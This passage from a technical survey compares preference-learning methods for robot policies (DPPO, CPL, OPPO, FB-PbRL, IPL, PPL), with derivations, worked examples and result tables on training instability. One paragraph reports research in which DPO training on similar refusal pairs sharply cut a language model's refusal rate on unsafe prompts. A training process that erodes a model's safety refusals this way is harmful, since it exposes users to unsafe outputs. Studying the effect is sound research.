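The method measures the straight-line distance between the policy's action $\tilde a$ and the recorded action $a_t$ at each recorded state, then averages these distances over the clip. If the recorded action for a two-joint arm is (0.5, 0.1) and the policy's action is (0.2, 0.5), the distance is 0.5.

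The loss then contrasts the two clips:

$$L(\pi) = -\log \frac{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)}}{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)} + e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^-)}}.$$

If the policy's distance is 0.2 to the preferred clip and 0.5 to the rejected one, the fraction is 0.57 and the loss is 0.55. Equal distances give a loss of 0.69. The version that An and colleagues used gives the rejected clip less weight, because otherwise the policy could move away from both clips by the same amount without increasing the loss.

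The fraction resembles the Bradley–Terry model, but DPPO uses it only as a training signal, without claiming that people choose clips with these probabilities. CPL and IPL have theorems that connect a low loss to good behaviour, but DPPO does not. A policy can resemble the preferred clips in every recorded state and still fail once a small error takes the robot to a state outside the recordings.

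### How different is this from CPL?

For the policies that robots often use, DPPO and CPL are almost the same method. With a bell-curve policy of fixed width $w$ around the suggested action $m(s)$, CPL's log-probabilities are negative squared distances, apart from constants. At $\gamma = 1$, the score of a clip is therefore

$$S(\sigma) = -\frac{\alpha}{2w^2}\sum_t \lVert a_t - m(s_t)\rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

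The constants are equal for clips of the same length, so they don't affect training. An and colleagues used a policy that outputs one action instead of a distribution because they found no difference in performance. Its distance at each step is $\lVert a_t - m(s_t)\rVert$. CPL sums squared distances, while DPPO averages unsquared ones.

Squaring the distance can change which action fits the preferred clips best. Suppose three preferred clips pass through the same state with the actions 0, 0 and 0.9, and the loss weights them equally. The total squared distance is smallest at their mean, 0.3, which none of the clips contains. The total plain distance is smallest at their median, 0. For a gripper that usually reaches a handle from the left and sometimes from the right, the median is safer.

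The two losses also differ in how they push the policy away from rejected actions. Suppose that, in the same state, the preferred action is 0.2 and the rejected action is −0.1. With squared distances, the loss keeps falling as the policy's action grows past 0.2, so training pushes it towards the limit of the robot's range. With plain distances, every action from 0.2 upwards has the same loss, so training pushes it no further. Both methods give the rejected clip less weight, which limits the overshoot.

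CPL and DPPO appear to differ little in practice. For their tests with human labels, Hejna and colleagues reused An and colleagues' code, made the policy probabilistic and replaced the loss. On each of the four walking and hopping datasets that both groups used, the two methods' published average scores differ by less than 3 points.

This makes CPL's theory somewhat less compelling. The proof that CPL recovers the best policy needs a network that can represent any policy, and a network whose actions always follow a bell curve of fixed width cannot. With such a network, CPL is better understood as imitation that moves the policy towards some clips and away from others. Its derivation matters more for policies with flexible probabilities, such as models that output actions as tokens, where the distance between actions has no obvious meaning.

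### A network that labels more pairs

DPPO trains a preference predictor on a few hundred human labels, then uses it to label pairs of unlabelled clips. The predictor is a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. It converts each step of a clip into a vector, combines the vectors and computes a preference score from the result.

With so little data, the predictor can learn odd distinctions. An and colleagues took a single recording, cut overlapping clips from it, each starting one step later than the last, and asked the predictor to compare neighbours. Its preference varied widely between clips that no person could have told apart. They added a smoothness term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

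$$\nu\,\big(P(\sigma \succ \sigma') - 0.5\big)^2.$$

Here $\sigma'$ comes from the same recording as $\sigma$ but starts slightly earlier or later. The shift is random, with a standard deviation of 20 steps, so two 100-step clips share at least 80 steps about two thirds of the time. The term pushes the predictor towards predicting no preference between them. This is sensible for most overlapping clips, but it will be wrong when the robot falls over in the few steps they do not share.

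After 10,000 training steps, the predictor labels random pairs of unlabelled clips for policy training, marking one clip in each pair as preferred. DPPO discards the predictor's confidence, so a prediction of 51% counts as much as one of 99%. An and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the method doesn't model mistakes in the human labels.

On a dataset of Hopper recordings, removing the smoothness term made DPPO worse, but the term's exact strength mattered little. To test whether the term alone could explain DPPO's advantage, An and colleagues then added it to Preference Transformer, a two-stage method that fits a transformer reward model and then runs IQL.

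| Method | Average score, pen-handling | Average score, Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer with IQL | 48.0 | 44.1 |
| The same with the smoothness term | 51.8 | 49.4 |
| DPPO | 75.7 | 51.0 |

An and colleagues conclude that optimising the policy directly plays a critical role, and the pen results support this. But in Kitchen, the smoothness term closes about three quarters of the gap, and the remaining 1.6 points are well within the variation between training runs. The Kitchen figure is somewhat uncertain, because the smoothed baseline has the same mean and standard deviation on both Kitchen datasets, which may be a copying error. When the researchers combined Preference Transformer with conservative Q-learning, a different offline algorithm, the smoothness term barely changed the averages.

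### Is the predictor a reward model under another name?

Hejna and colleagues argue that the predictor is neither a reward nor an advantage function, since it evaluates only whole segments. This matters for robots because Q-learning needs a reward at each step.

An experiment with language models by An and colleagues makes the distinction between learning with and without a reward model less clear. They trained a predictor on 161,000 human comparisons between answers and used it in two ways. DPPO used only the predictor's choice of winner in each pair, while the competing method, PPO, used the predictor's output as its reward. When people judge a complete answer once, most researchers call a model that scores the whole answer a reward model.

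In robotics, the predictor still avoids some of a reward model's problems. It does not have to treat a clip's score as a sum over steps, so it could learn that people care most about how a movement ends. A wrong prediction also mislabels only one pair of clips, whereas small reward errors can add up over many steps in a $Q$-value. In the robot experiments, the predictor labels only recorded clips, so the policy gains nothing by finding a new movement that the predictor would overrate.

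The predictor shares other problems with reward models, though. It has to learn from the same few labels and can overfit them, and somebody has to choose its size and when to stop training. It also applies what it learned from bad labels to thousands of new pairs. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked the human labels for the pen-handling task against the task's reward. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in the other. The reward in this task is sparse, so the people may have judged something else, such as how controlled the hand looked, rather than labeled carelessly. Either way, a predictor trained on 100 such labels is unlikely to have learned the task's reward.

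DPPO is therefore best described as two rounds of supervised learning. The first trains a model to predict the person's preferences, and the second trains the policy on those predictions. CPL did the same in its tests with human labels. In the MetaWorld experiments, where a script supplied thousands of comparisons, CPL trained the policy directly on the script's labels.

### Searching for a preferred code

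Comparisons can also select a behaviour that the robot has already learned to imitate. Offline preference-guided policy optimization, or OPPO, which Kang and colleagues published in 2023, works this way. Yang and colleagues describe it as a policy conditioned on a latent code, a short list of numbers that summarises a recording. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder compresses each recorded trajectory into a code $z$, and a policy $\pi(a|s,z)$ learns to reproduce the trajectory from its code.
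2. The method searches for a code $z^*$ that lies closer to the codes of preferred clips than to those of rejected ones.
3. The robot acts with $\pi(a|s,z^*)$.

The search uses a contrastive loss with a margin $m$. A typical form is

$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert z^* - z^+\rVert - \lVert z^* - z^-\rVert + m\big),$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the codes of the preferred and rejected clips. With $m = 1$ and distances of 0.4 and 0.9, the loss is 0.5. Once the rejected code is at least 1 unit further away than the preferred one, the loss is zero and the pair stops influencing the search.

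DPPO measures distances between actions, while OPPO measures them between codes that summarise behaviour. Two clips can show a robot opening a drawer in much the same way with different joint movements, and a good encoder would place their codes close together. The policy can learn to imitate from recordings without labels, so the comparisons only have to determine the few numbers in a code. Yang and colleagues used a code of 16 numbers in their OPPO settings.

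OPPO's weakness is that $z^*$ may not be the code of any real recording. It could lie between two very different behaviours, giving the policy an input that was absent from its training data. Even with a good code, the policy mostly reproduces behaviour from the data, because OPPO has no value function that could join the start of one recording to the end of another.

### Learning about the future before the task

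Yang and colleagues' method, FB-PbRL, also searches for a vector, but it pretrains a model of where actions lead, using a forward-backward representation, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021. This representation is based on the successor measure, the discounted number of future visits to each state-action pair after the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$.

Suppose that after pulling the handle, the robot can expect 6 discounted steps with the drawer open and 4 with it closed. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step with the drawer open and 0 for each step with it closed, the $Q$-value of pulling is 6. If the task changes and the rewards are swapped, the $Q$-value under the same policy is 4, and computing it requires no new data. But the best policy changes with the task, so these expected step counts also have to depend on the task.

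FB-PbRL represents a task by a vector $z$ and learns two networks whose product approximates the visit counts:

$$M(s,a;s',a') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a').$$

The backward network $B$ describes the state-action pairs that the robot may visit, and the forward network $F$ describes where an action leads if the robot then performs task $z$. Given a reward function, the task vector is the average of $B(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over the data, and the $Q$-function follows as

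$$Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

Pretraining needs no rewards or preferences. It samples many task vectors $z$, learns the visit counts for each, and trains a policy that takes $z$ as an input. The networks learn these counts by dynamic programming, since the visits expected from one state depend on those expected from the next.

To find the person's task, Yang and colleagues give each clip the average $b_\sigma$ of its $B$ vectors and use the Bradley–Terry formula:

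$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{e^{z^\top b_{\sigma^+}}}{e^{z^\top b_{\sigma^+}} + e^{z^\top b_{\sigma^-}}}.$$

If $B$ had only two components, one for how far the drawer is open and one for how fast the gripper moves, clip A might average (0.8, 0.1) and clip B (0.1, 0.3). With $z = (0.8, -0.6)$, their scores would be 0.58 and −0.10, and the predicted chance of choosing A would be 66%. If people chose A more often than that, training would change the direction of $z$ to give openness more weight relative to speed. Real components rarely have such a clear meaning.

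In the simplest version of FB-PbRL, both networks stay frozen and the comparisons determine only $z$, typically a few hundred numbers. This problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. But general-purpose features may describe the person's task badly, and the fitted $z$ can end up far from the vectors of all the recorded clips. The full version therefore continues to train $F$, $B$ and the policy together with $z$. Each round has four updates:

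1. Recorded steps update $F$ and $B$, so that the visit counts remain accurate for the current $z$.
2. Comparisons update $B$, which moves the vectors of preferred clips closer to $z$.
3. The same comparisons update $z$.
4. The policy moves towards actions with a higher $F(s,a,z)^\top z$.

Pretraining took about 20 hours and fine-tuning about 10. The same pretrained model can be used for several tasks on one robot, so the average training time per task falls as tasks are added. But the recordings have to be broad enough. In a simulated maze with four rooms, the data contained few visits to the bottom-right room, and FB-PbRL almost never learned to reach a goal there.

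Yang and colleagues' derivation suggests that their method learns a linear reward model, although they present it as needing no reward model. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r(s,a) = B(s,a)^\top \psi$, and put this reward into the partial-return model. Pretraining keeps the features close to uncorrelated and equally scaled, and in that case $z$ equals $\psi$. The task vector $z$ then holds the weights of the reward model, and $B(s,a)^\top z$ gives the reward for any single step.

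They also tested a version with a separate reward network, which did worse in all three groups of tasks they compared. Both versions contain a reward, so the result supports fitting the reward on pretrained features but is little evidence of whether a robot can learn without one.

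## Why does training become unstable, and what prevents it?

A direct method can fit every comparison and still produce a bad policy, because its loss depends only on the difference between two clips' scores. That difference does not determine how likely the policy is to reproduce either clip, or how often it takes actions found in neither. The policy can therefore become less likely to reproduce the recorded behavior while its loss keeps falling. Contrastive preference learning (CPL), direct preference optimization (DPO) and inverse preference learning (IPL) all have a version of this problem.

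### Policies that fit equally well

Hejna and colleagues give a small example with one state and three actions. People compare only the first two actions and choose each equally often. The CPL loss is then lowest whenever the policy gives these two actions the same probability. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) does this, but so does (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), which takes the third action 80% of the time although nobody has judged it. Both have a loss of 0.69 per comparison.

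Larger problems have the same gap. Each comparison constrains one weighted sum of log-probabilities, and a robot dataset usually has far fewer comparisons than state-action pairs. Any change to the policy that preserves all these sums also preserves the loss. The changed probabilities may no longer sum to 1, but an action absent from the data can take up the difference. Hejna and colleagues use this construction to show that infinitely many policies can share the lowest loss. For some of these policies, the most likely action in a state is absent from the data.

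A second difficulty arises when people always prefer the first action to the second. The loss then approaches zero only as the second action's probability approaches zero, which drives that action's implicit advantage towards minus infinity. The third action's probability is still undetermined, since the policies (1, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.8) both have zero loss. Most robot datasets label each pair of clips only once, so every pair looks unanimous.

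A reference policy doesn't break the tie. Suppose it gives three actions probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and people compared only the first two. The loss uses the reference probabilities only for those two actions, and they cancel because they are equal. The policy (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) would be the best one if the third action's reward were about $2.8\beta$ higher than the others', and no comparison rules that out.

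Hejna and colleagues break the tie by giving the rejected clip less weight, an idea they adapted from An and colleagues. Their main version of CPL multiplies its score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$L_\lambda(\pi) = -\log \frac{e^{S(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S(\sigma^+)} + e^{\lambda S(\sigma^-)}}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a loss of 0.88 and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) has a loss of 1.43. Raising both clips' scores by the same amount $\delta$ does not change the ordinary loss, but in the new loss it adds $(1-\lambda)\delta$ to the log-odds. So among policies that fit the choices equally well, the new loss is lower for those that make the recorded actions more likely.

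Adding $\lambda$ to the loss can distort the probabilities the policy learns. Suppose there are only two actions and people choose the first 90% of the time. At $\alpha = 1$, the ordinary loss gives the actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, while $\lambda = 0.5$ gives them about 95% and 5%. Also, the theorem that CPL recovers the best policy from unlimited data applies only to the loss without $\lambda$.

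### Running past the preferred action

With continuous actions, a single comparison can push the policy too far. Take a robot with one joint and a policy that is a bell curve of fixed width centred on $m$. As in CPL's MetaWorld experiments, let the log-probability of an action $a$ be $-(a-m)^2$ plus a constant. With the earlier example's preferred action of 0.2 and rejected action of −0.1, the predicted log-odds at $\alpha = 1$ are

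$$-(0.2-m)^2 + (-0.1-m)^2 = 0.6m - 0.03.$$

The squares of $m$ cancel, leaving a straight line. At $m = 0.2$, the policy already suggests exactly the preferred action, yet it predicts the person's choice with only 52% probability, and the loss is 0.65. Reducing the loss to 0.1 would require $m = 3.8$. The preferred action's log-probability peaks at $m = 0.2$, while the rejected action's can fall without limit. Past 0.2, both actions become less likely, and the loss falls only because the rejected action's log-probability falls faster.

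A reference policy with the same width and centre $m_0$ changes the log-odds to $0.6(m - m_0)$, which still grow without limit as $m$ increases. The objective behind DPO penalises leaving the reference policy, but it weighs that penalty against the reward, and the reward difference that best fits a unanimous choice is infinite.

Giving the rejected action less weight does create a finite optimum. For a preferred action $a^+$ and a rejected action $a^-$, it lies at

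$$m = a^+ + \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(a^+ - a^-).$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$ the policy stops at 0.5, overshooting the preferred action by the full distance between the two actions. A policy that started at 0 would end up further from the preferred action than it began. The policy would stop at 0.3 with $\lambda = 0.25$ and at 1.1 with $\lambda = 0.75$.

More comparisons can work better than $\lambda$ here. Suppose 0.2 also beats 0.5 in the same state. The second comparison pushes the centre down while the first pushes it up, and the two balance at exactly 0.2. This may be another reason why CPL did better when each segment appeared in many comparisons, because good actions are then more likely to have rejected actions on both sides.

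If the policy can also learn the width $w$ of its bell curve, the log-odds become $(0.6m - 0.03)/(2w^2)$. Whenever $m$ is closer to the preferred action than to the rejected one, narrowing the curve raises the log-odds without limit. At $m = 0.2$, they are 0.09 for a width of 0.71 and 4.5 for a width of 0.1. Even $\lambda = 0.5$ no longer gives a finite optimum, so the policy can collapse towards a single action unless the width has a minimum. Hejna and colleagues fixed the width on MetaWorld but let the policy learn it in their tests with human labels. They found a minimum width crucial for PPO, their reinforcement learning baseline.

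### When preferred answers become less likely

The drop in the preferred action's probability also occurs in language models, where researchers have studied it most. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where training lowers the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred answers. Since probabilities sum to 1, other answers must become more likely. The paper calls this benign if those answers are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

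Each run of the experiment used one prompt with one-word answers. The prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed. The model first had some supervised training on the preferred word, and was then trained with DPO on a single comparison. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
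|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

Displacement tended to be catastrophic when the two words had similar meanings. A language model scores each word by comparing a vector for the word with a vector for the text so far. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. If "No" is preferred to "Never", most of what their vectors share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with disagreement. If a step in that direction adds 0.5 to the score of "No", subtracts 0.5 from "Never" and adds 2 to "Yes", the model will now say "Yes",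 even though the score of "No" has risen relative to "Never" as intended.

The effect can undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer certain refusals over other refusals or harmful answers, its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented this, and worked better than adding an imitation term to the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers fell sharply on test prompts as well as on training examples.

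A bell-curve policy has a simpler version of the same problem. As its mean $m$ moves from 0 to 0.5, the log-probability of the preferred action 0.2 falls by 0.05 and that of the rejected action −0.1 falls by 0.35, while that of 0.5, an action nobody compared, rises by 0.25. Removing similar pairs may not help here, because with a fixed width the push on $m$ is proportional to the distance between the two actions, so nearly identical actions hardly move the policy.

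### Measurements on robots

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, measured the effect on a real robot with two arms. Their policy was a vision-language-action model that uses flow matching: it starts from random noise and moves it step by step towards an action, following a learned velocity field. The probability of an action is hard to calculate in such a model, so the researchers used the field's squared prediction error on that action in place of the negative log-probability. The implicit reward is then

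$$r(s,a) = \frac{\beta}{2}\big(\text{error of reference policy} - \text{error of current policy}\big).$$

Reducing the policy's error on the preferred action lowers the loss only until that error reaches zero, but increasing its error on the rejected action can keep lowering the loss because that error has no upper limit.

The test task required the robot to insert cosmetic containers into the slots of a holder with sub-centimetre accuracy. When the robot was about to fail, an operator stopped it, returned it to an earlier point and demonstrated the right movement. Software then built a correct action for states along the failed path by blending smoothly into the demonstration. Every informative pair consisted of two actions in the same state, so the missing state values that cause trouble for DPO on ordinary robot clips can't explain the results.

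Under plain DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred actions fell to around −100. At the $\beta$ of 3.5 that Wu and colleagues used, this means that the policy's squared error on those actions was about 57 higher than the reference policy's. The preferred actions still scored higher than the rejected ones throughout training. Because the loss measures only that difference, training appeared to be going well even though the robot had almost stopped succeeding.

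| Training loss | Success, familiar positions | Success, new positions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13% | 5% |
| DPO and imitation | 87% | 70% |
| Imitation only | 90% | 75% |
| DPO and proximal regulariser | 88% | 81% |
| All three | 94% | 91% |

The imitation term trains the policy on the preferred actions. The proximal regulariser adds, for each of the two actions,

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log \text{logistic}(r) + \log \text{logistic}(-r)\big].$$

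This is lowest at $r = 0$ and grows by about half a unit for each further unit of implicit reward in either direction, so it keeps each action's probability close to its value under the reference policy.

Adding imitation to DPO greatly improved the robot's performance but left it slightly worse than imitation alone. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the rejected actions, whose implicit reward kept falling while imitation held up that of the preferred actions. The comparisons became useful only once the regulariser limited both implicit rewards, and most of the gain came when the objects were in positions absent from the demonstrations. This is strong evidence that DPO needs an added constraint, but it comes from one task and one round of training on 40 corrections, so the exact ranking of the better variants could differ elsewhere.

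In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise. They used DPO as a baseline and collected new comparisons from the current policy in each round. Training was unstable because the policy could lower the loss by increasing its errors on rejected actions instead of reducing its errors on preferred ones. They capped the rejected action's contribution to the loss, penalised any increase beyond the cap, and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy after each round. They also limited the size of each update and averaged the network's weights over time. They report that these changes made training much more stable, but they introduced them together, so it is unclear which mattered most.

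The collapse that Verma and colleagues saw when they removed the imitation term from PREFINE fits this pattern too.

### How the remedies compare

The table shows which centre $m$ minimises each loss for the one-joint robot when 0.2 is preferred to −0.1. It assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 1, the width is fixed, any reference policy is centred on 0, and any added term has the same weight as the comparison.

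| Loss | Best centre $m$ |
|---|---|
| Comparison only | No limit |
| With a reference policy | No limit |
| With a reference policy and $\lambda = 0.75$ | 1.10 |
| With a reference policy and a target of 0.5 for the log-odds | 0.83 |
| With a reference policy and the proximal regulariser | 0.65 |
| With $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.50 |
| With imitation of the preferred action | 0.34 |
| With imitation of both actions | 0.19 |

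Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, penalises the squared difference between the log-odds and a fixed target, so a unanimous choice can't push the log-odds to infinity. But the target doesn't determine which responses gain or lose probability during training. When Razin and colleagues repeated their one-word experiments with IPO, the preferred word again became less likely, sometimes while a word with the opposite meaning became more likely.

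Imitation keeps the policy closest to the data in this example, but it is only as good as the behaviour it copies. Imitating both actions pulls the policy towards their midpoint, 0.05, whichever one the person preferred. With a heavier weight on imitation, the person's preference would barely affect the policy.

Hejna and colleagues tried three kinds of regularisation for CPL on simulated robot arms:

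- **Less weight on the rejected clip**, with $\lambda = 0.5$. This performed best overall and became their main version.
- **An imitation term** on all the recorded actions, without $\lambda$.
- **A reference policy** learned by behaviour cloning, combined with $\lambda = 0.75$.

The comparison appears as learning curves and covers only MetaWorld tasks with scripted labels and a fixed-width policy. On a drawer-opening task, CPL generally worked at every $\lambda$ tested, although more tuning of $\lambda$ would have improved the result. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, helped CPL and every method it was compared with.

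Pretraining, by contrast, leaves the loss unchanged and changes only where training starts. The three-action example shows why this can matter. If the three probabilities can be adjusted separately, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both minimise the loss, so training that starts at either one stays there. Pretraining with behaviour cloning makes preference training start close to the recorded actions, which may lead to a solution nearby. But it can't stop the centre of a bell curve from later moving past the preferred action.

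In the MetaWorld experiments, CPL first imitated every clip in the preference data, including rejected ones, then learned from the comparisons. This pretraining improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. Hejna and colleagues suggest that it helps when unfamiliar actions are especially harmful. When most of the recordings are poor, a policy that imitates them may be a bad starting point. Hejna and colleagues left out pretraining in their tests with human labels.

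Stopping training early is another safeguard, and the published CPL scores depend on it. Supervised methods like CPL can overfit the comparisons, often much sooner than reinforcement learning methods such as P-IQL. For every method, the researchers tested the MetaWorld policies every 5,000 steps, or every 2,500 with camera images, smoothed the results over eight consecutive tests, averaged them across training runs, and reported the highest point. This procedure assumes that someone can tell when to stop. In simulation, the tests took about 1,200 to 2,500 episodes per training run. On a real robot, each test takes time and may break something, and the training loss doesn't show when to stop if it keeps falling after the robot's behaviour has started to get worse.

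### Why inverse preference learning can diverge

IPL doesn't raise or lower action probabilities directly, so it becomes unstable in a different way. Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine two properties of its implicit reward $r_Q$.

The comparisons don't determine the overall level of the implicit reward, because adding a constant to it doesn't change which behavior is preferred. This property is called shift invariance. A two-stage method freezes its reward model before learning $Q$, so $Q$ has a fixed target. In IPL, each policy improvement raises the values, and the implicit reward can rise with them. Hejna and Sadigh explain that the optimal $Q$ may then keep rising, so training never reaches it.

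A network can easily fit a few hundred human labels. Once it fits them all, doubling every reward makes its predictions more confident and lowers the loss further, so training tends to increase the scale of the rewards.

The penalty $\lambda\, r_Q^2$ limits both. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in CPL.) Suppose people always prefer one of two 64-step clips, and every step has an implicit reward of $x$ in the preferred clip and $-x$ in the other. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the best compromise between fitting the preferences and keeping the penalty small is an $x$ of about 0.06. The clips' totals then differ by 7.7, which is enough to predict the choice almost perfectly, so the penalty stops the growth without preventing a good fit. The penalty is more restrictive for very short clips: with one step per clip, the predicted probability of the preferred choice would be only 74%.

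Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL without the penalty on eight datasets with human preferences. Four cover walking and hopping tasks from D4RL. The other four come from RoboMimic, a collection of recordings of people steering a robot arm to lift a cube or move a can.

| Dataset | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 73.6 | 10.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 74.5 | 52.8 |
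| Walker, medium-replay | 59.9 | 4.9 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.5 | 58.8 |
| Lift, skilled operators | 97.6 | 85.2 |
| Lift, mixed operators | 87.2 | 52.6 |
| Can, skilled operators | 74.8 | 25.4 |
| Can, mixed operators | 57.6 | 13.8 |

In both the robot-arm tasks and the walking and hopping tasks, the score fell by a larger share when the recordings were of mixed or lower quality. One possible reason is that imitation alone works well when the recordings are good. IPL's last step imitates recorded actions weighted by their advantage, so even badly wrong weights do limited harm if most of the actions are worth copying.

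Including the penalty matters much more than its exact strength. In many cases, only large changes to $\lambda$ had much effect. The choice of value update can matter more than the exact value of $\lambda$. On the Walker medium-expert dataset, replacing implicit Q-learning with extreme Q-learning lowered the average from 108.5 to 75.2 and raised the standard deviation between training runs from 0.6 to 23.4. On Hopper medium-replay, the same change raised the average from 73.6 to 80.4. Extreme Q-learning uses an exponential loss, so a few large errors in $Q$ can dominate an update, which may explain the unstable runs.

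Even with the penalty, IPL's performance can still peak early in training and then fall. On Hopper medium-replay, IPL scored 73.6 after a million steps, but with early stopping it would have beaten Preference Transformer's 84.5.

Although IPL's runs drifted during training, IPL was no less reliable overall than two-stage methods. Across the eight datasets, its final scores had an average standard deviation of 4.8 points between training runs, compared with 8.2 for the researchers' own version of P-IQL and 9.1 for Preference Transformer.

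## Does it matter which policy produced the data?

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) scores a clip by the optimal advantages of its actions, so the score doesn't depend on which policy controlled the robot. Hejna and colleagues count this as a strength, because it lets CPL learn from recordings of any origin. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that it becomes a weakness when the recordings come from policies of different quality. Their method, PPL, labels each clip with the policy that produced it and uses that label in the score.

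### Two definitions of regret

The disagreement is about what the robot does after the action. Let $\mu$ be the behaviour policy. The two candidate scores are

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s), \qquad -\text{regret}_\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

The first is the optimal advantage, which assumes that the robot acts optimally from the next step on. The second assumes that the robot keeps following $\mu$.

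Suppose the corridor robot is five steps from its goal, with a reward of −1 per step, and takes one step towards the goal. The optimal advantage of that step is 0. But if the robot, following $\mu$, would then turn back once before walking to the goal, the total return is −7 instead of −5, and the regret is 2.

CPL gives a bad action inside the clip a low score, and it assumes optimal behaviour only after each action. Cho and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the assumption when they describe CPL as treating every trajectory as if the optimal policy had produced it.

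### Likelihood mismatch

In one example, a dataset mixes recordings from an optimal policy and a weaker one. Of the two states being compared, $s_2$ looks better in the weaker policy's recordings, with a score of +10, and $s_1$ looks better in the optimal policy's, with a score of +20.

With policy labels, the two results are compatible, since $s_1$ can be worth more to a robot that can use it. Without labels, a learner that assumes all the data came from the optimal policy has to treat the conflict as chance. Cho and colleagues call this likelihood mismatch. For example, suppose $s_1$ is worth 20 to the optimal policy and nothing to the weaker one, while $s_2$ is worth 10 to both. If three quarters of the recordings come from the weaker policy, $s_1$ appears to be worth 5 on average, and the learner chooses $s_2$.

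CPL never averages outcomes like this, because it learns only from which clip the person preferred. The mismatch can affect CPL only through the labels, if people mark a clip down because they expect the robot to waste a good position. Even then, the problem arises only for clips that end before the task does, because a clip that runs to the end of the task includes the weak policy's later mistakes, and CPL scores them like any other actions.

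### The policy deviation theorem

To use regret without learning a value function, PPL needs to express $Q^\mu$ through action probabilities. Cho and colleagues prove that in maximum-entropy learning

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^\mu(s,a) = \alpha \bar D(s,a), \qquad \bar D(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{l\ge 1} \gamma^l D_{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot|s_l)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|s_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $s_l$ is the state $l$ steps later if the robot follows $\mu$. The reason is that using $\mu$ instead of $\pi^*$ for a single step costs exactly $\alpha D_{KL}$ in that step's state. Adding the discounted costs of all later steps gives the total.

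We can check this with the two ways of gripping the drawer handle. At $\alpha = 1$, the best policy uses the better grip 62% of the time and the worse grip 38%, and the state's value is 1.474. A policy that uses the worse grip 90% of the time gets an average reward of 0.550 plus a randomness bonus of 0.325, so the state's value under that policy is 0.875. The difference between the two values, 0.599, equals the divergence between the two policies.

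The optimal advantage equals $\alpha \log \pi^*(a|s)$, so the full score of a step is

$$-\text{regret}_\mu(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a|s) - \alpha \bar D(s,a).$$

The first term is CPL's score. The second subtracts a penalty for how far $\mu$ would stray from the best policy over the rest of the rollout. As in CPL, training replaces $\pi^*$ with a learnable policy $\pi$. Lowering the loss on a preferred clip makes the recorded actions more likely and moves $\pi$ closer to the policy that produced the clip, while lowering it on a rejected clip does the opposite.

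Summing this score over a clip can count the same mistake several times, whereas CPL counts it once. Each step's penalty covers all the steps after it, so a deviation at step 11 also lowers the scores of the ten steps before it.

### What the working version computes

Calculating $\bar D$ exactly would require new rollouts from every step of every clip. PPL instead treats the next $L$ recorded steps as its one sample of what $\mu$ does, and averages over them without discounting. A clip's score becomes

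$$\alpha \sum_t \Big[\log \pi(a_t|s_t) - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\mu(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l})}{\pi(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l})}\Big].$$

Setting the look-ahead $L$ to 0 removes the second term and reduces PPL to CPL. Like CPL, PPL gives the rejected clip half weight.

With like terms collected, the log-probability of the clip's first action counts once, and the log-probability of any action preceded by at least $L$ steps counts twice. The terms with $\mu$ do not contain $\pi$, so they only shift the predicted log-odds of each comparison by a fixed amount. This shift changes the size of the comparison's gradient with respect to the policy, but not its direction. In this form, PPL is CPL with less weight on the early steps and a margin that depends on the policy labels.

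The approximation also loses much of the theory's intended benefit. The objection to CPL concerned what the robot would do after the clip ends, but the approximation reuses recorded steps, so it looks ahead only within the clip.

In an appendix, the second term uses full divergences between $\mu$ and $\pi$ instead of the probabilities of the recorded actions. A policy label then provides more information because it includes the probabilities of actions that $\mu$ could have taken but did not. For preferred clips, the added information works like extra imitation data.

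### PPL against CPL on mixed data

Cho and colleagues compared the methods on six MetaWorld tasks. They recorded a policy that succeeds about half the time, and made a mixed dataset by adding recordings from one that succeeds 20% of the time. An expert agent supplied the labels, as in the CPL experiments. The table gives success rates for sparse data, in which each segment appears once.

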